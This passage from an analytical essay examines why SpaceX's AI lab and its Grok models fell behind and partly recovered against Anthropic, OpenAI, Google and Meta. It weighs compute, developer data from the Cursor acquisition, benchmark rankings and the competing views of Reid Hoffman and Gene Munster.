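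Musk's own explanation, the lab's late start, is weak. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported that Grok 4 ranked highest on the same index in July 2025, when xAI was two years old. The lab had fallen behind by the time it was three. Moonshot AI also dates from 2023, and its Kimi K3 scored three points more than Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Grok 4's success does support the compute explanation, because its training run was the largest known at the time.

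A lab with few paying users has less revenue and less information about where its models fail in real work, and either could hold it back. SpaceX had ample cash, so low revenue was not a serious limit. The lack of information may have held it back, because labs learn where a model failed when developers reject its code, and Anthropic and OpenAI had far more developers as customers. This would help explain why SpaceX paid so much for Cursor.

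Grok was more popular for some uses than in the market as a whole. Its agents handled 20 percent of the online orders that AI placed during Cyber Week in November, according to figures from the fraud-prevention company Forter that Voss cites. A lab probably learns less about difficult coding from shopping orders than from Cursor's users.

### Google and Meta

Google has more computing power than any of the three companies, and Meta has had plenty for years, yet both fell behind. After Meta's Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg reorganized the company's AI work, invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort. By early September 2026, Meta ranked third among labs on the index, one place above SpaceXAI, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind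 the leaders.

Meta's recovery took more than a year and needed new people as well as more chips. SpaceXAI recovered faster but in a similar way, with a change of management, an expensive acquisition and a new source of data. The two cases suggest that a company with enough money and compute can rebuild a failing lab, though compute hadn't been enough to keep either lab from failing.

Google was only seventh in the September ranking, below Moonshot and Z.ai, two Chinese labs with far fewer chips. Axios reports that Google had lost many of its best AI researchers, including its chief scientist, and had suffered setbacks with Gemini. But it also ranked low partly because its latest release was Gemini 3.8 Flash, from a line of small, fast models, while its rivals had just released large ones. By 27 October, Gemini 4 Argon had raised Google to third. Google cannot have gained enough chips in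 under eight weeks to account for that rise.

Google's case also shows how little a correlation across a few labs can prove, because one lab's release schedule can make it strong or weak. In September, the order of the labs by compute was roughly Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. The index ranked them Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. The rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.14. Without Google it is 0.83.

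Comparing more labs would not solve the problem, because a lab with a great deal of money can buy chips, hire good researchers and pay for data, and may do well for any of these reasons. A model's success also affects how much compute its lab has. Anthropic's models sold well, which gave it the revenue to rent more chips. SpaceX rented out chips partly because its models sold badly, so Grok's smaller share of compute was to some extent a result of its weakness.

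To isolate the effect of compute, a lab would have to train the same kind of model several times with the same team and data, changing only the amount of computation. The experiments behind the scaling laws roughly follow this design, but they can't show how much of the difference between Grok and Claude comes from compute, because different teams built the two models with different data and methods.

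The October results give some support to the compute explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all had far more compute for their own models than SpaceX, held the first six places. Most of version 5 uses private questions or answers, which are harder for labs to train for, and the open-weights models fell much further behind on this version. Most of those models come from Chinese labs with fewer chips. Labs with less compute may be able to match the leaders on familiar tests but not on new ones, which could be what happened with Grok 4.6.

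### Hoffman and Munster

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, made the best-known case against SpaceX on a podcast in June. He said that SpaceX "isn't an AI company", that xAI was "a complete train wreck" on its third restart, and that SpaceX was using its high share price to buy its way into relevance. He called its data center business "a premium-priced CoreWeave", referring to a company that rents out GPUs. Hoffman is an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Lichtenberg notes, and was on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner.

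His description of the lab was out of date within two weeks, when Grok 4.5 took fourth place. He also thought Cursor's best days were over, but Cursor helped produce that model. The CoreWeave comparison has held up much better, because by the third quarter about half of SpaceX's revenue came from AI, most of it from renting out computing power.

Gene Munster, managing partner of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, took the opposite view after Grok 4.6 came out. "Elon just put OpenAI and Anthropic on notice," he wrote. He predicted that Grok would be first on the Artificial Analysis ranking by January, at least two months before Musk expected to lead, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk May Have a New AI Powerhouse on His Hands* (2026). Munster's firm could gain if investors agree with him about a company whose shares it owns.

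Munster relied on Grok 4.7 and on Grok 5, which he expected in November. Grok 4.7 came out about a week later than he expected and didn't take first place. Grok 5 had not come out by the end of November. He also said that Grok 4.7 would be the first model to use Cursor's data, but SpaceXAI had already trained Grok 4.5 with Cursor. The scores that impressed him therefore already included some of the gain he was waiting for.

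Hoffman and Munster agreed about compute but little else. Hoffman thought SpaceX had plenty of it but no real lab, while Munster expected better data to put Grok in the lead. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, was more cautious than Munster in the same week of August, telling Axios, "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic."
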